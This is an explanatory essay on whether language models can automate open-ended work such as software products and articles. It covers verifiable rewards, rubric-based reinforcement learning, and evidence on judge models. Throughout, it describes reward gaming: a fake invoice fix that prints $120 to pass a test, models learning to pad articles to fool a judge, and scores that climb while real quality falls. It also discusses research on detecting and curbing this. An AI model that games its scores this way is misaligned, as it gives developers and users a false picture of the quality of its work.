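# Automating Open-Ended Knowledge Work: Software, Articles and the Growth of Output

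## Open-ended work and why checking it matters

Knowledge work is work that produces information, such as computer programs, reports, designs or news. Some of it is open-ended, meaning that a task has many acceptable results and no automatic test can fully determine whether a given result is good. For example, if an editor asked a hundred competent writers for a 3,000-word feature article on the decline of a town's main street, each would write a different article, and quite a few of the articles would be publishable.

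Programming work is routine engineering when it is well specified and existing tests largely determine whether it has succeeded. Suppose a programmer's invoicing software adds sales tax twice, so that a $100 invoice taxed at 20% comes to $144 instead of $120. A colleague has already written a test, a short program that enters the $100 invoice and checks that the total is $120. For most purposes, the programmer's job is finished when the test passes.

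People now give both jobs to language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and code. Many of these models work as agents, taking many steps with tools to edit files and run programs. They have improved faster at the tax bug than at the article. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable and on open-ended tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human tester needs. In METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR updated the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing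 exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results fit the same pattern, but the two tasks were chosen for their bearing on AI research, so they are weak evidence about journalism or software products.

The first question is whether AI systems can automate open-ended work, chiefly building whole software products and writing articles, as well as they automate routine engineering. The second is how the answer affects how fast output can grow. Checking matters to both questions because developers need some check to train a model on a task, and anyone who wants to use the result needs to establish that it is good enough. The time or money this takes is the verification cost.

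### How a score trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of human text. This gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but only a weak tendency to produce a repair that works rather than one that only looks plausible. Reinforcement learning strengthens that tendency by having the model try a task many times and adjusting it towards the attempts that score higher.

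In the tax bug example, the training program gives the model the faulty code and a description of the fault, and the model writes, say, eight different repairs. Another program runs the test on each. If two repairs pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing repairs are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The training program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to make the choices in the passing repairs more likely and those in the failing ones less likely. This comparison within a group is the core of group relative policy optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives as the prominent example of such training and which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The full method also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. If all eight repairs had failed, each score would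 equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the task. The main statistical difficulty with this training is that successes can be too rare to learn from.

The score in this example is a verifiable reward: a program computes it by checking the result, against a test suite or a known answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where such programs exist, among them mathematics (software that compares formulas or checks proofs), code (tests), factual questions (a database lookup) and games (who won). It writes the quantity that training tries to make small as, in slightly shortened form,

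$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, y is an attempt, and y* is the reference that the checking program, verify, uses to score it. Minimizing the expression means raising the average score while keeping the last term small. That term grows as the model π_θ drifts from an earlier copy of itself, π_ref, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The developers have to build everything they want from the work into verify.

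Automatic checks make practice possible on a large scale. Suppose training covers 10,000 assignments with eight attempts at each. If the assignments are bug repairs and each test takes one second, one computer can check all 80,000 attempts in about 22 hours, and a hundred computers can do it in under 15 minutes. An editor who spends 15 minutes on each article would need 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, to check the same number of drafts. The editor would also probably judge the last thousand by a different standard from the first.

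A check takes little effort to run, but writing one may take much more. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its windows and buttons, a trainable task needs a fixed starting state, a reference state in which the task is complete, and a program R that scores the state. R must give 0 at the start and 1 at the reference state. For the tax bug, this means that the test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the setup and the score all have to agree, so *UI-Mate* generates them automatically. It then adds a separate stage to test and repair the scoring programs, since a program can meet both requirements and still fail to check what the instruction asks for. A "repair" that prints $120 on every invoice would pass the tax test. Raising the score in this way, without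 improving the work, is called reward gaming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats incorrect solutions that pass a check as the only way verifiable rewards can fail. That is fair up to a point, but it means the rewards depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

### Karpathy's argument

The best-known case for treating checkability as the key to automation is *Verifiability*, a short post by Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy argues that anyone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a programmer could write the job out as explicit rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers can now also choose an objective and use training to find a neural network that does well against it. He therefore suggests asking whether a machine can verify the result of a job, because if it can, a model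 can practise. For practice, he says, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

Fixing the tax bug easily meets all three conditions. The training program can restore the faulty code instantly, each attempt uses few resources, and the test provides the score.

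A new software product, such as a court-booking app for tennis clubs, is harder to classify. The code resets as easily as the invoicing code, although each attempt may take an agent hours. Tests can confirm that a booking goes through and that two players cannot reserve the same court at the same time. But it takes months after release to learn whether clubs will pay for the app. A release also can't be reset, because a club that lost a Saturday's bookings to a fault won't judge the next attempt as a new customer would.

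A model can draft the article in about a minute and then write another draft, but the reporting is harder to repeat because a shopkeeper can be interviewed for the first time only once. The biggest problem is the reward, because a program can count the words and follow the links but has no comparable way to establish that the main street deserved 3,000 words or that the ending works.

Karpathy sees only two ways for a model to get better at tasks that fail the conditions. Skill learned on checkable tasks may carry over, or the model may fall back on imitation, which he considers weaker. He therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

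In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei splits verifiability into five properties: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the capacity to check many solutions at once, a score that tracks quality closely, and a score fine enough to rank solutions. As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because the solved benchmarks were then bound to be mostly checkable ones.

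Karpathy himself offers a rival explanation for part of the gap. In his talk *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy (2026) attributes the unevenness of models to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". For example, models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he thinks much of that came from someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to the training text. Code gets attention because it is worth a lot of money. If articles lag partly because no laboratory has tried very hard to improve them, effort could close some of the gap without any new way of checking. Karpathy also thinks that almost everything can be made verifiable "to some extent", and for writing he suggests a council of language models that judge another model's work. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a response to his original post, is less optimistic and warns that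 verification might prove harder than training the models was.

### Degrees of checkability

Wei's examples show how widely tasks vary in the time they take to check compared with the time they take to do. Solving a sudoku takes time, but checking the solution takes almost none. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, as the colleague who wrote the invoice test did. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but once a good set of tests exists, anyone can check a new solution quickly.

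A task may be hard to check for two separate reasons: a machine can't check the output, or people don't agree on what good output looks like. *AI came for work that is easy to grade* (Neely, 2026) summarises an argument by Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, who asks about both. Code does well on both. A machine can grade a poem for its form, but not for whether it is any good. The distinction matters for articles. Most people agree that a quotation should be accurate, but checking it takes hours because someone has to ring the person quoted. Two good editors may disagree about whether the article is interesting, and more time spent checking won't give them a shared standard.

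Software is harder to check than it looks, because tests can miss faults that nobody thought of. Wei remarks that a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works, but this is true only of the parts a layperson sees. Karpathy had an agent build MenuGen, an app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service, and the agent's code matched payments to accounts by email address. A customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe would have paid and received nothing, while someone trying the app with a single address would have seen it work. A test could catch the fault, but only after someone had thought of the customer with two addresses.

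Tests of behaviour cannot measure some other qualities. One is maintainability, or how easily a programmer or an agent can change the code in the future. Tangled code passes the same tests as tidy code that does the same thing. Another such quality is usefulness. Karpathy later found that he could give the menu photograph to Gemini, Google's model, with a one-sentence request and get back the menu with the dishes drawn onto it. He concluded that MenuGen "shouldn't exist", which no test of the app could have shown. Consistent with this, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators score their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

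Parts of an article can be checked too. Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several language models certify that the factual claims are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. Some of these are much harder to check than others. A program can confirm that a cited report exists and contains the quoted sentence, but judging whether the report supports the claim takes a careful reader, human or machine, and judging whether the idea is new requires comparing it with everything already in print. The checklist also doesn't cover the choice of subject, so the article on the main street could pass all four checks in a week when the town needed one about its hospital.

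By the start of 2026, research on training had made little progress on open-ended work. Several groups had extended verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code, for instance by training a model to decide whether an answer matches a reference, but *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) points out that their experiments used answers of nearly ten words. Developers who want to train on longer work can score it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, but they then have the problem of making sure the criteria are good.

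### Five measures of output

Someone who says that AI has multiplied output may be counting any of five things.

| Measure | Software | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Lines of code, agent runs | Words drafted |
| Finished pieces | A feature or program that runs | A complete draft |
| Accepted pieces | A merged pull request; an app that an app store approves | An article that an editor publishes |
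| Pieces used | Programs that people install and keep opening | Articles that people read |
| Value to users | Time saved, errors avoided, enjoyment | Knowledge, better decisions, enjoyment |

A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which reviewers merge (accept) if they approve it. Test suites are mainly useful for the row for finished pieces, where they help a reviewer decide whether to accept a change. They provide very little information about the two rows below.

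The measures need not rise together. Suppose a magazine's writers finish ten drafts a week. The editor has time to read twelve and publishes half of what they read, so five articles appear. With AI, the writers finish forty drafts of the same average quality. The editor reads twelve and publishes six. Finished pieces have risen by 300% and published pieces by 20%, so the pass-through, the share of a productivity gain at one step that reaches the final output, is about 7%. If subscribers have no more time to read than before, the sixth article may only draw readers from the other five. Writing about journals and conferences that face a flood of AI-generated papers, the software researcher Martin Monperrus gives a rule: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." The editor here is a weak link, a necessary step that limits total output however productive the other steps become.

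Counting only what passes through an editor or an app store can miss some output altogether. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy on Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Karpathy says his own demand for software is "growing substantially" now that he can ask for anything, including dashboards and "bespoke single-use apps" for one project. No one reviews such an app or lists it in a store, so a count of accepted work leaves it out, even if it saved its only user an afternoon.

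## Training a model where there is no answer key

Unlike the invoicing repair, the article about a town's main street has no test, so a developer who wants to train a model on such articles needs another source of scores. The older solution is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that this takes many comparisons and that reward models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. A reward model also gives a single number without reasons, so the developer can't tell whether a draft scored well for its reporting or for its headings.

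A rubric sets out the reasons for a judgment in advance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational assessment, where a rubric turns an examiner's sense of quality into criteria that other examiners can apply. AI researchers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models and then began to train models on the scores.

### From a writing request to a score

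Suppose a training program gives a model a reporter's notes on the main street and asks for the article. The model writes four drafts. An editor, or another language model, has drawn up criteria for this article and given each one a weight. A judge model then reads each draft and decides whether it meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compute the score as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

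Here x is the request, ŷ is the draft and w_j is the weight of criterion j. The term c_j is 1 if the judge decides that the draft meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between requests with different numbers of criteria.

| Criterion (weight) | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the shops closed, with evidence from the notes (4) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
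| Attributes every quotation to a named person (3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out what the reader does not need (2) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Has an ending that the article has prepared (1) | No | No | No | No |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A verifiable reward uses the same formula, with one criterion and a program in place of the judge. Developers can also show the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall mark, instead of adding up weighted marks. This worked better than fixed weights in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, but it again hides how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

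### From a score to an update

As with the invoicing repairs, the training program compares each draft with the rest of its group. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, give the standard formula for the advantage of draft i, which is its distance from the group average divided by the spread of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

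R_i is the score of draft i and G is the number of drafts. The four scores above average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. For each draft, the program then calculates

$$L_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and changes the model's internal numbers to increase the average of L_i over the group, minus the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Draft i has n_i words, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability that the changed model gives to word t of the draft, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing. The clip function limits the change in these probabilities: if ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing by moving a word's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction.

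Every word in a draft has the same advantage, so if the first draft contains one dull paragraph, the update makes that paragraph more likely along with the good reporting. Training can separate the two only over many groups, in which some drafts have such a paragraph and others don't.

The update depends entirely on the judge's score. Suppose the fourth draft pads thin reporting with several paragraphs on the history of retail. The judge mistakes them for an explanation of why the shops closed, and is also misled by a grand last sentence. It therefore awards the criteria worth 4 and 1, and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

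| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 (padded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Score with the padding overrated | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Advantage | +1.18 | −0.17 | −1.52 | +0.51 |

The model now learns to pad. The error has also raised the group average from 0.6 to 0.725, so the model learns to avoid the second draft, even though the judge scored it correctly. Training pushes the model most strongly away from the third draft, which was at least concise. If the judge had instead added 0.1 to all four scores, the advantages would be the same as with accurate scores, so overrating every draft equally does little harm.

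*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this by splitting the judge's score J into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first part is the true quality of the draft, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of drafts, but bias doesn't, because a model can learn which features raise B and produce more of them.

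A model used as a judge could realistically overrate padded answers. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. It identified 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. Its scores were also too generous on average, which matters less.

### The first large test

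Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. OpenAI models first wrote a rubric for each question, working from a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, and a different OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them using the rubric. In the main baseline, GPT-4o-mini marked each answer out of ten without a rubric.

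The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors. It also did 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A single list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

A smaller experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations helps to show where the gain came from. Models trained on plain marks out of ten scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer while marking. Models trained with rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer, 35.9% when they were written with one, and 34.8% when doctors wrote them. The 32.0% result is the relevant one for articles, because a new story has no reference article. It suggests that writing out the criteria helps about as much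 as having an answer to compare with.

There are two reasons for caution. First, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final HealthBench scores, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. No human readers compared the answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond can't have this cause, since its questions have known answers, but that also makes it weak evidence about open-ended work. Second, many of the medical criteria were close to an answer key. For a question about treating a patient whose blood was too acidic, one criterion required a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A judge can check this almost as reliably as a program could, whereas deciding what a reader of the main street article doesn't need is a matter of taste.

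### Scores that rise while the work gets worse

Researchers can detect reward gaming by tracking a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this with a measure that was independent of both the training judge and its rubrics. The training score kept rising, but the independent score peaked and then fell, while the judge credited the model with more and more criteria that its answers didn't meet. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the gap between the two scores widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On ResearchQA, another set of questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. The paper argues that bias in the judge could produce this pattern only if the model was exploiting it, since a constant bias would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

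A cheaper way to detect gaming is to have stronger judges apply the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel and counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed. In medicine and science, each judge matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. The panel can catch a model that has learned to fool one particular judge, but it can't detect flaws that the rubric doesn't cover. If no criterion requires the article on the main street to be interesting, the panel will approve it even if it is dull.

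As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of the criteria at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is rewarded only some of the time. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this for story writing in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Dropping criteria raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

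*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. It argues that dropout and similar methods leave the rubric's faults in place. This seems right for the padded article. If half the steps dropped the criterion about explaining the closures, the reward for padding would halve, but so would the reward for a real explanation. A better criterion would require the judge to name the shops that closed and the evidence given for each closure, which the paragraphs on the history of retail could not supply.

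### Drafts that all score the same

As the model improves and every draft meets nearly every criterion, the scores bunch together. A group with identical scores is as useless for training as eight failed repairs. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) discard such groups and sample again.

Near-ties are worse. Suppose four drafts score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. Their advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, because the formula divides by the spread. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be a judge's error, affects the model as much as a difference of 0.2 did before. Some developers, including Motwani and colleagues, leave out the division, but then the updates shrink towards zero.

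Comparing drafts directly avoids the problem, since a judge may be able to say which of two good drafts is better even if it would give both of them nine out of ten. In the method of Jia and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, the judge first lists the ways in which two drafts differ. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences and gives each one a verdict v from −2 (the first draft is much worse) to +2 (much better). The comparison score is

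$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the first draft is much better on evidence, with weight 4, and slightly worse in its ending, with weight 1, it scores (8 − 1)/5 = 1.4. To save time, the training program picks one draft at random and compares the others only with that one. A group of 16 drafts then needs 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Programs also check whatever they can, such as a word limit, and add or subtract a fixed amount.

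Jia and colleagues tested the reward by training the same in-house model on the same data three times, each time with a different reward. The model averaged 68.4 on five public benchmarks with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with a rubric that scored each draft separately, and 71.3 with comparisons. Nearly three quarters of the overall gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. That benchmark tests how well a model judges creative writing, not how well it writes. The score on EQ-Bench, which covers emotional intelligence, fell by a point.

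This result comes from benchmarks, and no readers compared the trained models' writing. The judge itself was tested against human preferences. On a Chinese-language set of answer pairs, it chose the answer people preferred 82.3% of the time when it compared the two directly, and 76.2% when it scored them separately. So there is good evidence that comparison improves the judge's accuracy, but weaker evidence that it improves the trained model's writing. Comparison also takes a lot of computing power. Jia and colleagues ran the judge on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of the training time, more than writing the drafts did.

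Motwani and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft, use a simpler reward, the share of the other drafts in the group that a draft beats on one criterion:

$$R_{\text{pair}}(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{i \succ j}$$

The term y is 1 if the judge prefers draft i to draft j and 0 otherwise. If the judge ranks four drafts consistently, they always receive 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however good or bad they all are, so the scores can never bunch together. But a judge biased toward padding will still rank the padded draft above the second and third drafts and give it 2/3, so comparison alone does not correct bias.

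### Training that peaks and then declines

Rao and Callison-Burch, at the University of Pennsylvania, report a small training run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 402 requests that each contained several instructions and had an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria written by experts. They set aside one fifth of the requests for validation and trained on the rest. Gemini-3-Flash was the judge, at a total cost of about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth.

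Here the model got worse at what it was being trained to do, whereas in the usual pattern of reward gaming the training score keeps climbing while the quality falls. To deal with the decline, Rao and Callison-Burch tested the model on the 81 validation requests every five steps and kept the best version, from step 25 of 50. That version scored 0.795 on those requests, up from 0.756, and its answers were a third shorter, so padding doesn't explain the gain.

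However, keeping the best of ten versions makes the gain look larger than it is, because some will do well on 81 requests by luck. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this, and they also had the original model and the chosen version answer the requests again, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The difference shrank to 0.023, which chance could easily produce. No people rated the answers, so this run illustrates the decline better than it illustrates an improvement.

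Motwani and colleagues looked at the peak more closely. They trained each model to write stories using a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, and measured overall quality during training. Performance on the chosen criterion improved throughout the 200 steps, but overall quality rose until about step 100 and then declined. Similarly, a writer told only to develop the characters might improve the story at first and then neglect the plot.

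Their remedy is to add a new criterion every 100 steps, at about the point where the last one stops helping. The newest criterion carries half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}R^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1}R^{(m)}$$

R^(m) is the pairwise reward on criterion m, and k is the number of criteria so far. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/8. Difficulty doesn't seem to be what matters in ordering the criteria, although a curriculum in machine learning usually runs from easy to hard. On the story benchmark FictionBench, models trained with three random orders won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the model trained with the main experiment's order won 73.9%. On a second benchmark, the random orders gave win rates from 51.4% to 72.1%, and the main order gave 69.3%. The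 order may matter somewhat, or these measurements may be noisy, but there is no sign that the main order was better than a random one.

The judge in this method is a frozen copy of the model, made before training. This can work because a model may be better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. To test this, Motwani and colleagues had models write several stories for each request, compare them in pairs and choose a winner. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from.

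The results are among the better supported in this area. With a fixed rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' method, the win rate on FictionBench levelled off at 57.5% within a few hundred steps. The stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. The model trained with the new method kept improving past 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators, each of whom compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

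However, the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, was a weak opponent, small enough to run on a laptop. Against Qwen3-8B, a model of the same family and twice the size, training raised the win rate from 12.1% to 40.0%, as judged by GPT-5.2, but the trained model still lost more often than it won.

Motwani and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method, comparison and the schedule of new criteria, separately. Comparison mattered more in story writing. With comparison alone, the win rate on FictionBench was 69.6%, against 55.7% with the schedule and ordinary scores. On HealthBench, the schedule with ordinary scores gained 13.4% over the untrained model, and adding comparison raised the gain only to 14.6%. Their explanation is that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easier to verify, so a judge can score them well one answer at a time. If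 that is right, the value of comparing drafts depends on how checkable the criteria are, and articles need both kinds of scoring. A judge can check whether a draft attributes its quotations without seeing another draft, but it would judge openings better by comparing two.

### Who decides what good writing is

Someone also has to write the criteria, which is a large job because each request needs its own. If a criterion is missing, the model gets no reward for the quality it would have described. Duplicate criteria give a quality too much weight. If a rubric lists "clear", "easy to follow" and "readable" separately, clarity counts three times.

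Zhao and colleagues, at Renmin University of China, divide the work into three stages. A language model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that would matter for a particular request, with reasons. It then merges those that overlap until 5 to 8 remain. Finally, it divides the scale for each quality into bands and describes what a text in each band looks like. For an argument, a low band might cover evidence that is irrelevant, a middle band evidence that is relevant but doesn't support the conclusion, and a high band evidence with a clear explanation of the connection. The reward adds up the points and divides by the maximum:

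$$r(q,y) = \frac{\sum_k s_k(y,q)}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

The model that writes the text also sees the rubric, both in training and in use.

They built 19,000 requests with rubrics. The writing model first learned to imitate the highest-scoring of five texts by a larger model on 15,000 of them, and then practised on the remaining 4,000 or so with reinforcement learning. On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests that a separate judge model scores, the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.681 to 0.863. The comparisons between training methods show which parts helped:

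| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation with rubrics written in three stages | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric, about a quarter of the final system's total gain. Better rubrics added 0.097 before reinforcement learning began. Rubrics written in one step did not help with imitation. Most of *Writer-R1*'s gain therefore came from careful criteria and from selecting good examples to imitate. Karpathy regards imitation as the weaker way to learn.

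Four experts also scored anonymous texts. Their average rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The experts thus confirmed the direction and rough size of the gain. But they used the same criteria as the judge models, so their scores show only that the texts met those criteria better. An editor with other ideas about good writing might have been less impressed.

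A deeper problem is that a language model writes the criteria, and language models seem to rate their own prose more highly. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the introduction, from good academic papers and had two leading models write a replacement of about the same length. A judge model chose the replacement over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models. The replacement won every time when the comparison used a rubric that a model had written for the section. Training on such scores would move a model further from expert writing.

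This happened because the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section ought to mention. A section scored higher if it squeezed in the whole paper, and the human author's section lost points for leaving things out. The padded article had the same problem, but here the padding is needed to meet the rubric's criteria.

Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, assume that the expert's version is better and search for instructions that produce rubrics scoring it higher. In each round, a language model is given the current instructions and the cases where the resulting rubrics favoured the machine-written text, and it rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. The rubrics must reward quality, not superficial signs that a human wrote the text. In a trial with 13 papers, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the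 machine-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selection, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

These rubrics seem to measure writing quality to some extent, not just whether a human wrote the text. Li and colleagues tested this by scoring papers of different quality. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, the advantage should have been about the same for all three groups.

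They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, with these rubrics. After the first round, it scored 11.0 on the rubric it had trained on, where 10 is the human level. On a second rubric, built to find the remaining faults, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. The apparently superhuman score on the first rubric was largely reward gaming. Training on both rubrics restored the second score. On a third rubric, not used in training, the final model scored 9.6 and the untrained one 8.4.

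The method also worked for continuing stories, where the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every leading model in the comparison. It worked poorly for writing sections of Wikipedia articles, the closest of the three tasks to journalism. The score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9 without special training. Unlike the story task, the Wikipedia task gave the model only the title and heading, so it had to supply the facts itself.

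The researchers confirmed two of these gains themselves in very small blind tests, preferring the trained model's academic sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. The margins are too wide to be luck, but the researchers had designed the method, so they knew what it was meant to improve. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the claim that it writes better than the leading models still depends on judge models and on rubrics from the same research.

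Li and colleagues blame the Wikipedia result mainly on the judge used in training, which was weaker than the GPT-5.6 that scored the final outputs. When they gave the learned rubrics to a still weaker judge, the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, it again preferred machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections to human ones, because it couldn't detect the differences the rubrics described.

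## Does skill learned on checkable work carry over?

In rubric training, a judge scores the model's articles, but the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers would depend much less on these scores if practice on code and mathematics also made models better at writing articles and designing products.

### Routes from code to other work

General habits could carry over. Reinforcement learning makes every choice in a successful attempt more likely, including choices that aren't specific to the task. If code repairs tend to pass when the model reads the whole file before starting and rechecks its work before finishing, it will do both more often. A reporter also does better by reading all the notes first and rereading the draft at the end. But when the model repairs code, it can see from a failing test that the repair is wrong, and it gets a lot of practice at responding to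 such failures. No test fails when a paragraph of an article is dull, so the model could learn to reread its drafts without learning to notice what needs fixing.

Models could also improve by practising the checkable parts of larger tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a response to an interview discussed below, points out that more tasks are verifiable than it seems if the components of bigger tasks count. To write about the main street, a model has to count the shops that closed between two dates, find the right council minutes and keep to 3,000 words. Programs can score practice at all of these, but not the decision to open with the butcher's closure instead of the bank's. This route should help software more than articles, because checkable code makes up much of the court-booking app, while the count of closed shops takes up only a sentence or two of the article.

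Finally, developers can build a practice environment for each task they care about. Tom Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that one supplier, Mechanize, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a leading model. This is hardly carry-over, because the model practises the task itself, but a user of the finished model might not notice the difference.

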